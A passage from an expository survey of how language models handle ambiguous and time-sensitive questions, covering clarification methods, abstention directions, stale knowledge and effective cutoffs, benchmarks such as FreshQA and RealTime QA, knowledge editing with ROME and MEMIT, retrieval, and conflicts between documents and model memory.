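A clarifying question is useful only if the model can answer the interpretation that the user chooses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, therefore selected training questions by whether they were ambiguous to the model. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues extended this idea by distinguishing "world ambiguity", all the valid answers to a question, from "model ambiguity", the valid answers that a particular model has learned. In their example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett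 Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film can give only the second answer.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model knows by checking that it can get back to each one:

1. The model lists all plausible answers, six times.
2. For each answer on the combined list, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer.
3. It answers each clarified question ten times.
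4. The method keeps an answer if it is the most frequent result and appears at least six times.

If no answer survives, the system abstains. If one survives, it gives that answer, and if two or more survive, it asks for clarification.

Tang and colleagues corrected the errors in a set of 100 AmbigQA questions and compared the answers each method found with those the model could give when each reading of the question was spelled out. With GPT-5.4 mini, CircleClar's F1 was 74.1, compared with 63.9 for an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method and 59.4 for asking the model once to list the answers. With the larger GPT-5.5, the adapted method scored highest at 77.9, helped by a threshold tuned to each test, while CircleClar scored 68.9 and asking once scored 68.5.

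The single list improved greatly with model size, from 23.4 for Qwen3-4B to 68.5 for GPT-5.5. It also rarely included spurious alternatives for clear questions. On 100 of these, GPT-5.5's list was exactly right 84% of the time, the same as CircleClar's. Strong models may therefore not need an elaborate procedure to find the readings. However, CircleClar was better at choosing the right response in most of the tests, and telling the models directly when to answer, ask or abstain brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction.

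CircleClar's rule can fail when a model identifies a reading but can't answer it. For example, a model may identify the 1967 film but fail to name the actor who voiced its snake. Johansson's is then the only name left, and the system gives it even to a user who meant the older film. Naming the 2016 film in the answer would avoid misleading that user, and a system with a search engine could look up the other name. Like semantic entropy, the check misses errors that the model repeats every time.

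### Ambiguity inside the model

The two causes of doubt also leave partly different traces in a model's internal activity. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, studied these together with a third reason to abstain, harmful requests. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should make the model abstain:

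- **Ambiguous:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", paired with the same question about "the 2006 film".
- **Unknown:** a question about who wrote an invented novel, paired with one about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- **Harmful:** a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, paired with one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

A model represents a question at each layer as a long list of numbers, a vector. For each kind of pair, the researchers subtracted the average vector of the 64 questions that the model should answer from that of the 64 it should not. They scaled the difference to length 1, which gave an "abstention direction" r, and then changed the model's vector x while it was working:

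x′ = x + m × r

A positive m pushes the model towards abstention, which here includes asking the user to clarify, and a negative m pushes it away. The main tests used Qwen3-4B with m = 16 and m = −16. Adding the ambiguity direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more on ambiguous questions. For example, the unmodified model confidently gave a wrong answer to a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

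Adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on clear questions, so it affects the model's general tendency to abstain as well as its response to ambiguity. The model's internal activity for ambiguous and clear questions did not separate well at any layer, but the activity for the other two kinds of pair did.

The three directions overlap slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 between ambiguous and unknown, 0.19 between unknown and harmful, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less on questions about invented things, but barely affected its refusal of harmful requests. Subtracting the harmfulness direction had wider effects. For example, when asked about a character called Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model originally answered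 that it didn't recall her, but after the change it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey, as having played her.

Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and used the same kind of artificial pairs to find the directions and to test them. They measured whether the model abstained, but not the quality of its clarifying questions. Still, their results suggest that a developer who trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests should check whether it has started to guess more often.

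## Answers that change with time

A model can read a question correctly, recall what it learned and still give a stale answer, because the facts have changed since.

### How a correct answer becomes stale

Facts go out of date at different rates. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) sorted questions by how often their answers change. The breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping never changes, the number of models Tesla sells changes over several years, and Brad Pitt's most recent film changes within a year or less. The rate can also vary for a single question. A vote count changes by the minute on election night but stops changing once officials certify it. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by their rate of change and by whether that rate depends on the situation. Language models had more trouble with questions whose rate depends on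 the situation, especially when the answer changed often.

A language model learns from text written over many years, which contains both old and new versions of a fact. Suppose ten pages in the training data complete the sentence "The transport minister is", eight with the old minister's name and two with the new one's. Training rewards the model for matching these proportions, so it gives the old name a probability of about 0.8 and the new name about 0.2. Its most likely answer is therefore the old name, even though it has also learned the new one.

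*ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an experiment in which four open models scored the earlier officeholder above the later one for 4% to 10% of the changes of office studied, although they could still produce the later one. Adding one line to the prompt with the date restored the later holder in 61% to 81% of these cases.

Developers usually publish a single knowledge cutoff for a model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish this from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely. They measured it in three steps:

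1. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They calculated each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is low when the model gives the actual words a high probability. For a text of N tokens,

   perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

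| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None from Wikipedia's own site | Around January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years earlier than its copy of Wikipedia. Most of its training text comes from large crawls of the web, and a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training data predate 2023. The programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

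Removing duplicates from training data can make a model's knowledge older. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on the Pile, a collection that deliberately includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia pages from the web then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

On *New York Times* articles, the models tested did match their stated cutoffs. A stated cutoff can therefore be right for one source and wrong for another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model for tax advice when its advertised cutoff is 2023 but its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

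Perplexity shows which version of an article a model predicts best, but not which answer it will give to a question. The main results also cover only open models from 2024 or earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the real cutoff of a commercial model is hard to establish even when the developer states one. Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned from some text written after their official cutoff.

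### Why a fixed test misses stale answers

SQuAD cannot detect outdated answers, because the correct answer to each question depends on a passage that never changes. When researchers reuse such questions without the passages, a fixed answer list can mark an outdated answer correct and the current one wrong. If 100 of a test's 1,000 reference answers have gone out of date, a model with perfect current knowledge scores 90%, while a model whose knowledge stopped on the day the test appeared can score 100%. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge and found that a considerable share of their reference answers were outdated.

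### New questions every week

A benchmark can avoid outdated reference answers by using each question only while it is new. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues did this with news quizzes in *RealTime QA* (2022). Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the websites of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*. Other researchers could submit answers until the next set appeared.

The team also ran its own systems every week. From June 2022 to June 2023, they answered 1,470 questions, first with the options and then without them. The table shows the results for GPT-3, a language model from before ChatGPT:

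| Text given to GPT-3 | Correct, multiple choice | Exact match, no options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 15.3 |
| Five passages from Wikipedia in December 2018 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| The openings of five news articles found by Google | 66.5 | 34.6 |

Old Wikipedia passages did not help, so the gain came from having current text. About a tenth of the questions did not require recent information, such as one about when Internet Explorer, which Microsoft had just retired, first came out. Members of the team answered 300 of the multiple-choice questions using Google and got 96.7% right.

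GPT-3 often gave an outdated answer when the search results did not contain the correct one. In July 2022, one question was which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The reference answer was Boris Johnson, although a British prime minister is not a head of state. Google returned only older articles, including two from August 2021 about the resignation of Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York. GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo", even though the prompt included the date of each article. It should have abstained or requested another search.

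Kasai and colleagues checked the answers from the first six weeks by hand. The search failed to find the answer for 34% of the questions, and GPT-3 drew the wrong answer from the articles for another 13%.

Telling GPT-3 the date did not help when it had no articles. Its exact-match score over those six weeks was 7.3 with the date and 9.0 without it. A date may help a model choose between two answers it has learned, as in the experiment on office holders, but it cannot supply news from after the model was trained.

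### FreshQA

Vu and colleagues took the opposite approach with FreshQA, which keeps its questions and updates their answers. The test began with 500 questions in four groups of 125: those with never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing answers, and those with false premises. For example, the question of which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open has a false premise because he did not play. Questions can move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become fast-changing if he remarried.

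The researchers scored each response in two ways. Relaxed scoring requires the main answer to be right but tolerates outdated or invented details that do not significantly affect it. Strict scoring rejects a response that contains any invented detail. A response that warns that its information may be out of date passes strict scoring only if the answer has clearly not changed. Both methods require the model to point out any false premise in the question.

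Vu and colleagues also developed FreshPrompt, a way to give a model current information without retraining it:

1. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged.
2. It collects the search results, along with extras such as Google's answer box and related questions.
3. It lists each result with its source, date, title and a short extract, from oldest to newest, and keeps only the most recent ones (ten for GPT-4).
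4. It adds five worked examples that show how to reason from such a list to an up-to-date answer.
5. The model then answers the question.

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed strict scoring on 26 April 2023. The Google row uses the answer box or, if there was none, the extract from the first result.

| System | All | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False premise |
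|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | 39.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 28.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6 | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 |

On its own, GPT-4 answered about 20 of the 250 slow-changing and fast-changing questions correctly and declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones. Larger models did not reliably do better on these questions, since a larger model trained on the same text has no more information about later events. An outdated answer can occasionally be right by luck. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the latest winner when the researchers wrote their paper, so a model trained in 2021 could have named it from old data.

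FreshPrompt also raised GPT-4's score on never-changing questions by 30 points, so search filled gaps in its older knowledge as well as bringing it up to date. Search also reduced the number of invented details. Under relaxed scoring, GPT-4 scored 46.4 alone and 77.8 with FreshPrompt, and the gap between relaxed and strict scores shrank from 17.8 points to 2.2.

The number of search results mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4 with one result, 70.6 with five and 77.6 with fifteen. When given only the extracts, it scored 74.8 with them sorted by date and 72.4 with them in random order.

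With FreshPrompt, an instruction to check the premise raised GPT-3.5's score on questions with false premises from 36.3 to 59.7 but cut its score on the other questions from 62.5 to 27.1. Tests of false premises had already shown this side effect. GPT-4 gained six points on questions with false premises and lost only three on the rest.

### Newer tests and models

Search still leaves strong models with many errors on harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, selected questions with fast-changing answers from FreshQA and from two more difficult sets, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. The published percentages imply 144 questions, so a difference of one or two points between models means little. The table shows six of the thirteen models:

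| Model | All, no search | All, with search | FreshQA, with search | SealQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 75.5 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 | 75.5 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 79.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 10.9 |

SealQA scores are low partly because its creators revised each question until leading models consistently failed. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

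To find the cause of each error, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had found the necessary information. They then gave the model only the pages that supported the right answer. If it answered correctly, they added the other search results and ran it again. If it then failed, it had the right information but had followed a conflicting page.

This was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models. In 2022, by contrast, GPT-3's errors on RealTime QA came mostly from searches that missed the answer. Better search finds more of the right pages, but also pages that contradict them.

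Choosing the newest page does not always resolve the conflict. In an example from Hu and colleagues about who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, an outdated page from before February 2024 shows two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, tied with four wins. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins only among performing artists. FreshPrompt's preference for recent results would help with the older page but could do harm with the newer one. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier tests almost all the misleading pages were older than the right one, so a model could do well by always trusting the latest date.

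Multiple-choice tests can also hide stale knowledge. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a 2025 test based on time-stamped reports from the World Health Organization and two cloud computing services. Models were 6% to 31% less accurate on facts that had changed. They often picked the current answer from a list but wrote an outdated one when they had no list, and people normally ask chatbots questions without giving a list of answers.

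*ViAdminShift* uses questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to distinguish outdated knowledge from missing knowledge. It stores the answers from before and after the reform, and it includes administrative units that did not change. A model that gives the old answer is out of date, while one that also fails on the unchanged units probably knows little about Vietnamese administration.

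### Ten weeks of daily questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by Full Fact in October 2026, tested chatbots on questions that matter to people in the United Kingdom. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists asked the same 22 questions on topics including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the responses were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent and balanced.

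The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots quoted a weekly payment of £8.86 for asylum seekers, which the government had raised to £9.95 more than a year earlier, in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old figure as current.

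The same chatbot could be right one day and wrong the next. Several were asked what year England last won a major football trophy, and they answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. This suggests that the chatbots had access to both answers but did not reliably choose the newer one. Repeating the question daily made such errors easier to catch. If a chatbot gives an outdated answer one day in five, a researcher who asks only once has an 80% chance of missing it.

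Current sources did not prevent every error about dates. On 4 August, Gemini miscalculated the number of migrants who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result, 12,210, was too high because it still included the arrivals on 1 August.

Several chatbots also presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Like the SituatedQA system that tended to assume the United States, they filled in a place that the user had not specified. But naming the place does not always help. In a separate Open Data Institute study, which used more than 22,000 prompts about public services, the open model Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide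 unreliable answers about public services*, the models in that study rarely replied that they did not know an answer.

Full Fact's study is evidence that these errors persist in widely used products, but its 22 questions are too few, and too centred on British public life, to give an error rate for chatbots in general. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, pointed out that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether or not their information was current. One possible cause of the errors is that a chatbot with a search tool does not always use it when it should. *LLMLagBench* warns that such systems may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date when the wording does not make this explicit.

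### Keeping the reference answers current

A test of current knowledge can become outdated, just as a model can. To keep updates to FreshQA manageable, Vu and colleagues recorded a review date for each question and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. They promised regular updates but acknowledged that some answers would be wrong in the meantime, and suggested that volunteers could submit corrections.

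Outdated answers were still a problem in 2026. Hu and colleagues checked apparent model errors by hand and found that some were errors in the tests. In 76% of these test errors, the right answer had changed, and in another 10% the web page given as evidence no longer supported the answer.

RealTime QA avoids revisions by replacing its questions with new ones that news websites write. But each question is useful only for a short time. GPT-3's scores with Google held up for about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then fell substantially as the search results shifted to later events. Researchers can test a new system on old questions only if it uses no information from after the original deadline, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained since then.

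Automation can reduce the work of keeping answers current. *ViAdminShift* lists tests that generate questions from databases with dated entries or compare successive copies of Wikipedia. These tests can cover only what the source records, and they inherit its delays and mistakes. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) builds a test around code that researchers can rerun. The prompt includes the current time and an instruction to convert words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates before searching. Fetching answers with code at test time removes the need to store them, but someone still has to repair the code when a website changes.

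Putting a date in the question, as SituatedQA does, removes the need to update the answer. The answer to "Who was Britain's prime minister on 15 September 2026?" will not change. But a dated question does not test whether a system can work out what is current, and a model trained a few years later may be able to answer it from memory.

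## Ways of keeping a system's knowledge current

A developer can keep a question answering system current by training its model on new text, by changing single facts in the model's weights, or by giving the model current documents to answer from.

### Training on new text

The most direct way to update a model is to continue its original training with newer text. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) compared this with retraining from scratch, using about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020 and questions each dated in 2020. About half the questions are about articles from the month before the question's date, and the rest are about articles from any time since 2007.

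They trained three versions of a language model with 448 million parameters:

- **Stale:** trained on articles up to the end of 2019.
- **Updated:** the stale model, trained further each month on that month's 100,000 or so new articles.
- **Retrained:** trained from scratch on all the articles up to the end of 2020.

Retraining took 200,000 steps and each monthly update took 10,000. A developer who wants a new model every month would need 2.4 million steps a year with retraining but 120,000 with updates.

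When the models answered from memory, each extra month of articles raised the updated model's score, almost entirely because it did better on recent questions. It still lagged behind the retrained model. It also gradually forgot some of what it had learned earlier, and its score on questions about the past fell to about 5% below the retrained model's. This forgetting is mild, but the experiment covers only twelve updates of a small model.

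Further training also works better for facts about frequently mentioned names. F1 was about 10 points higher on questions about them, because the model had more text to learn from. An update cannot cover events after its last article, so even monthly updates leave a gap of up to a month.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a single fact without training on large amounts of text. The developer first has to know where the model stores the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for this location by running a model three times on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

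1. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal activity at every layer and word.
2. In the second, they added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably lose the answer.
3. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activity at one word and one layer to its recorded value.

The effect of that one piece of activity is

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one value restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

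The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single value in a middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and little came from attention.

Their editing method, ROME, treats one of these layers as a lookup table. A matrix W turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which represents what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

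1. It averages the layer's keys for "Space Needle" over 50 short contexts. This gives the key k\*.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that k\* leads to v\*:

   W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves Wk\* + v\* − Wk\* = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the update uses it to change the layer's output less for those keys, in order to protect other facts.

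Meng and Bau's group tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by inserting 7,500 false facts one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the sentence. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit.

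An edit works in only one direction, however. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Facts that follow from an edit

When one fact changes, others usually change too. Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami also changed his league and his country of residence. ROME fits its new value to a single statement and does not compute which other facts must change.

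Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of tests for these further facts, called RippleEdits. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Two steps, through the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
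| Two steps, through Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unaffected facts | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose related facts the model already knew before the edit. Even so, the editing methods averaged 38% to 66% across the tests. The new fact almost always carried over to other names for the subject, but after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got only 26.5% of the logical consequences and about 38% of the two-step questions right.

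Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit, probably because more facts depend on those subjects. After ROME edited randomly chosen facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the model got 53.8% of the logical consequences right, compared with 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

In many of the failures, the edit had damaged related knowledge without updating it. Of 200 failed answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME, only 20.5% repeated the old answer, while 45% were responses such as "unknown" and 34.5% were wrong in some new way.

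Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the model's weights. This beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA and more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, a larger open model. Many more editing methods have appeared since, but the title of *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) indicates that the problem was still a research topic that year.

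### Thousands of edits

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. At each layer, MEMIT computes the change with the smallest total error on the new facts and a sample of what the layer already stores.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. The model then recalled 96.7% of them, or 89.7% with reworded questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model recalled 21.0% of the new facts and its accuracy on unrelated ones fell to 0.9%. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), a MEMIT batch of this size takes about nine hours on GPT-J.

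Facts change at different times, however, so edits have to be made in succession. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model edited repeatedly with MEMIT slowly loses earlier edits and other facts, and later breaks down altogether, although it lasts longer than with ROME. One likely reason is that MEMIT protects a general sample of stored knowledge, which does not specifically include the earlier edits.

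In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested lifelong knowledge editing at a realistic scale. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the additions and changes into 506,035 questions, more than 3,300 a day. They then updated five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

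With ROME and MEMIT, accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred edits, which is only a few hours' worth of changes at that rate. WISE, which keeps edits in separate copies of some weights, avoided the collapse. But its benefit faded, and after 10,000 edits the model did no better than before the updates.

Ordinary further training did better than any of the editing methods. Thede and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on each new batch of facts. This worked well for the first 100,000 facts, after which the model began to forget. Blending the new weights with the previous ones after each batch slowed learning at first, but the model kept improving on the new facts, with little forgetting, through all 500,000.

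Looking up the facts worked best. The system stored every updated question with its answer and, for each new question, gave the model the two most similar entries. It correctly answered almost all of the stored questions and 78.6% of the reworded ones, and took at most twice as long per answer. The test favours this method because the stored entries were the test questions, whereas a real system has to find the answer in a document written for another purpose.

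Even here, facts that follow from an update remained a problem. For example, one pair of facts is that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the thing that podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so the search has little to match. The search found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and when it did, the models often failed to combine them.

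### Searching for current documents

A system that retrieves documents first uses the question as its search query or has the model write one or more queries. A search engine then ranks the documents. The system puts the best passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

StreamingQA used a neural network to search for relevant passages. The network turned the question and each six-sentence passage into lists of 768 numbers, then picked the passages whose lists most closely matched the question's. New articles could be added to the collection without any training. Adding them was enough to produce most of the improvement on recent questions, and the system showed almost no forgetting.

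Updating the model as well still helped, especially with frequently mentioned names. Because many articles mention these names, the search is more likely to rank the wrong article first, and a model with recent knowledge can make up for some of these errors.

Adding dates can also improve the search. When Liška and colleagues added the date to each question and article, the typical gap between the article found and the right one shrank from 1,101 days to 41 on recent questions, and the share of these questions with the right passage among the first 20 results rose from 43% to 57%. Dates did not help with questions about the past, perhaps because the search confused the date of asking with a second date that these questions often contain, such as "in May 2017" or "3 months ago". One system had an F1 of 47 on questions with an explicit date and 36 on those with a relative one.

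### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Finding a current document helps only if the model uses it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between a document and the model's memory, between two documents, and within the model's memory, as when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, studied the first kind. They took questions that a reader answered correctly and replaced the answer everywhere in the passage. One passage then stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the reader still answered "Germany". This is the overstability that Jia and Liang found in SQuAD readers, with a different cause. Longpre and colleagues measured it as

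memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a reader gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substituted one to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

A reader trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not occur in training. It therefore ignored the passage mainly when it had memorised the answer. The ratio on familiar questions rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training with poor search results also raised the ratio, since a reader learns to rely on memory when the passages often lack the answer.

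A reader that selects spans from a passage, as in SQuAD, almost never gave the memorised answer, because the altered passage no longer contained it. But the change still made the reader choose a different wrong span at least 15% of the time.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and exact match on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0.

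Current models tend to make the opposite error, accepting false text over facts they could recall from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from memory and then received the sentence as a "new source", the figures fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The models adopted the false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

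Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference from 2021 to the passages, because a passage with one name swapped still contains clues to the original answer, while a short, fluent sentence contains none. The models are also very different, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Either way, a model that follows whatever page it is given will correct its outdated knowledge when the page is accurate and pick up errors when it isn't.

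Facts that change often most need correcting from documents, but they may also be the hardest to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were least likely to follow a document on such facts. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect for facts with frequently edited Wikidata entries, but his questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

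Researchers have also tried to control whether a model answers from the document or from its memory by strengthening or weakening the attention heads that promote each source. *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that the same head can promote a different source when the conflict between them changes slightly, so adjusting one head is unreliable. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) concludes that existing methods still tend to favour one source instead of choosing between them case by case.

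### When documents disagree

A web search often returns old and new versions of a fact together. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators read the top ten Google results for each question and labelled the kind of disagreement they found, including disagreement due to outdated pages. Google's short extracts often left out the context needed to explain the disagreement, so a system that reads only these extracts, as FreshPrompt does, can miss why two pages differ.

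Models also have preferences unrelated to which page is right. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a study of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which models favoured evidence that agreed with their memory. An outdated page therefore has an advantage when the model's memory is outdated in the same way. Larger models also favoured evidence that came later in the prompt. When results are ordered from oldest to newest, as in FreshPrompt, this preference helps only if the newest page is right.

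### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots with their own search tools. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC news services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. Each question gave the day's date, had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

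The last column of the table gives the share of responses that cited the BBC. It comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

| Chatbot | Correct (%) | Cited the BBC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 0.0 |

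These are high scores for events only hours old. GPT-3 with Google scored only 66.5% on RealTime QA's weekly quizzes in 2022. However, the answer options help. When Suzgun and colleagues removed them from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, though the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead may also be partly due to its having written the questions.

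Without search, accuracy on the US and Canada questions dropped by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. This was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, because a model can often infer a likely answer from what it has learned about a continuing story. Grok 4 had the largest drop, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 a day out of 25 questions.

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote Hindi fluently, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to search. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English industry page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

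Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, and the chatbots answered questions about these less accurately in every language. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, which may have caused English pages to rank higher in the results.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

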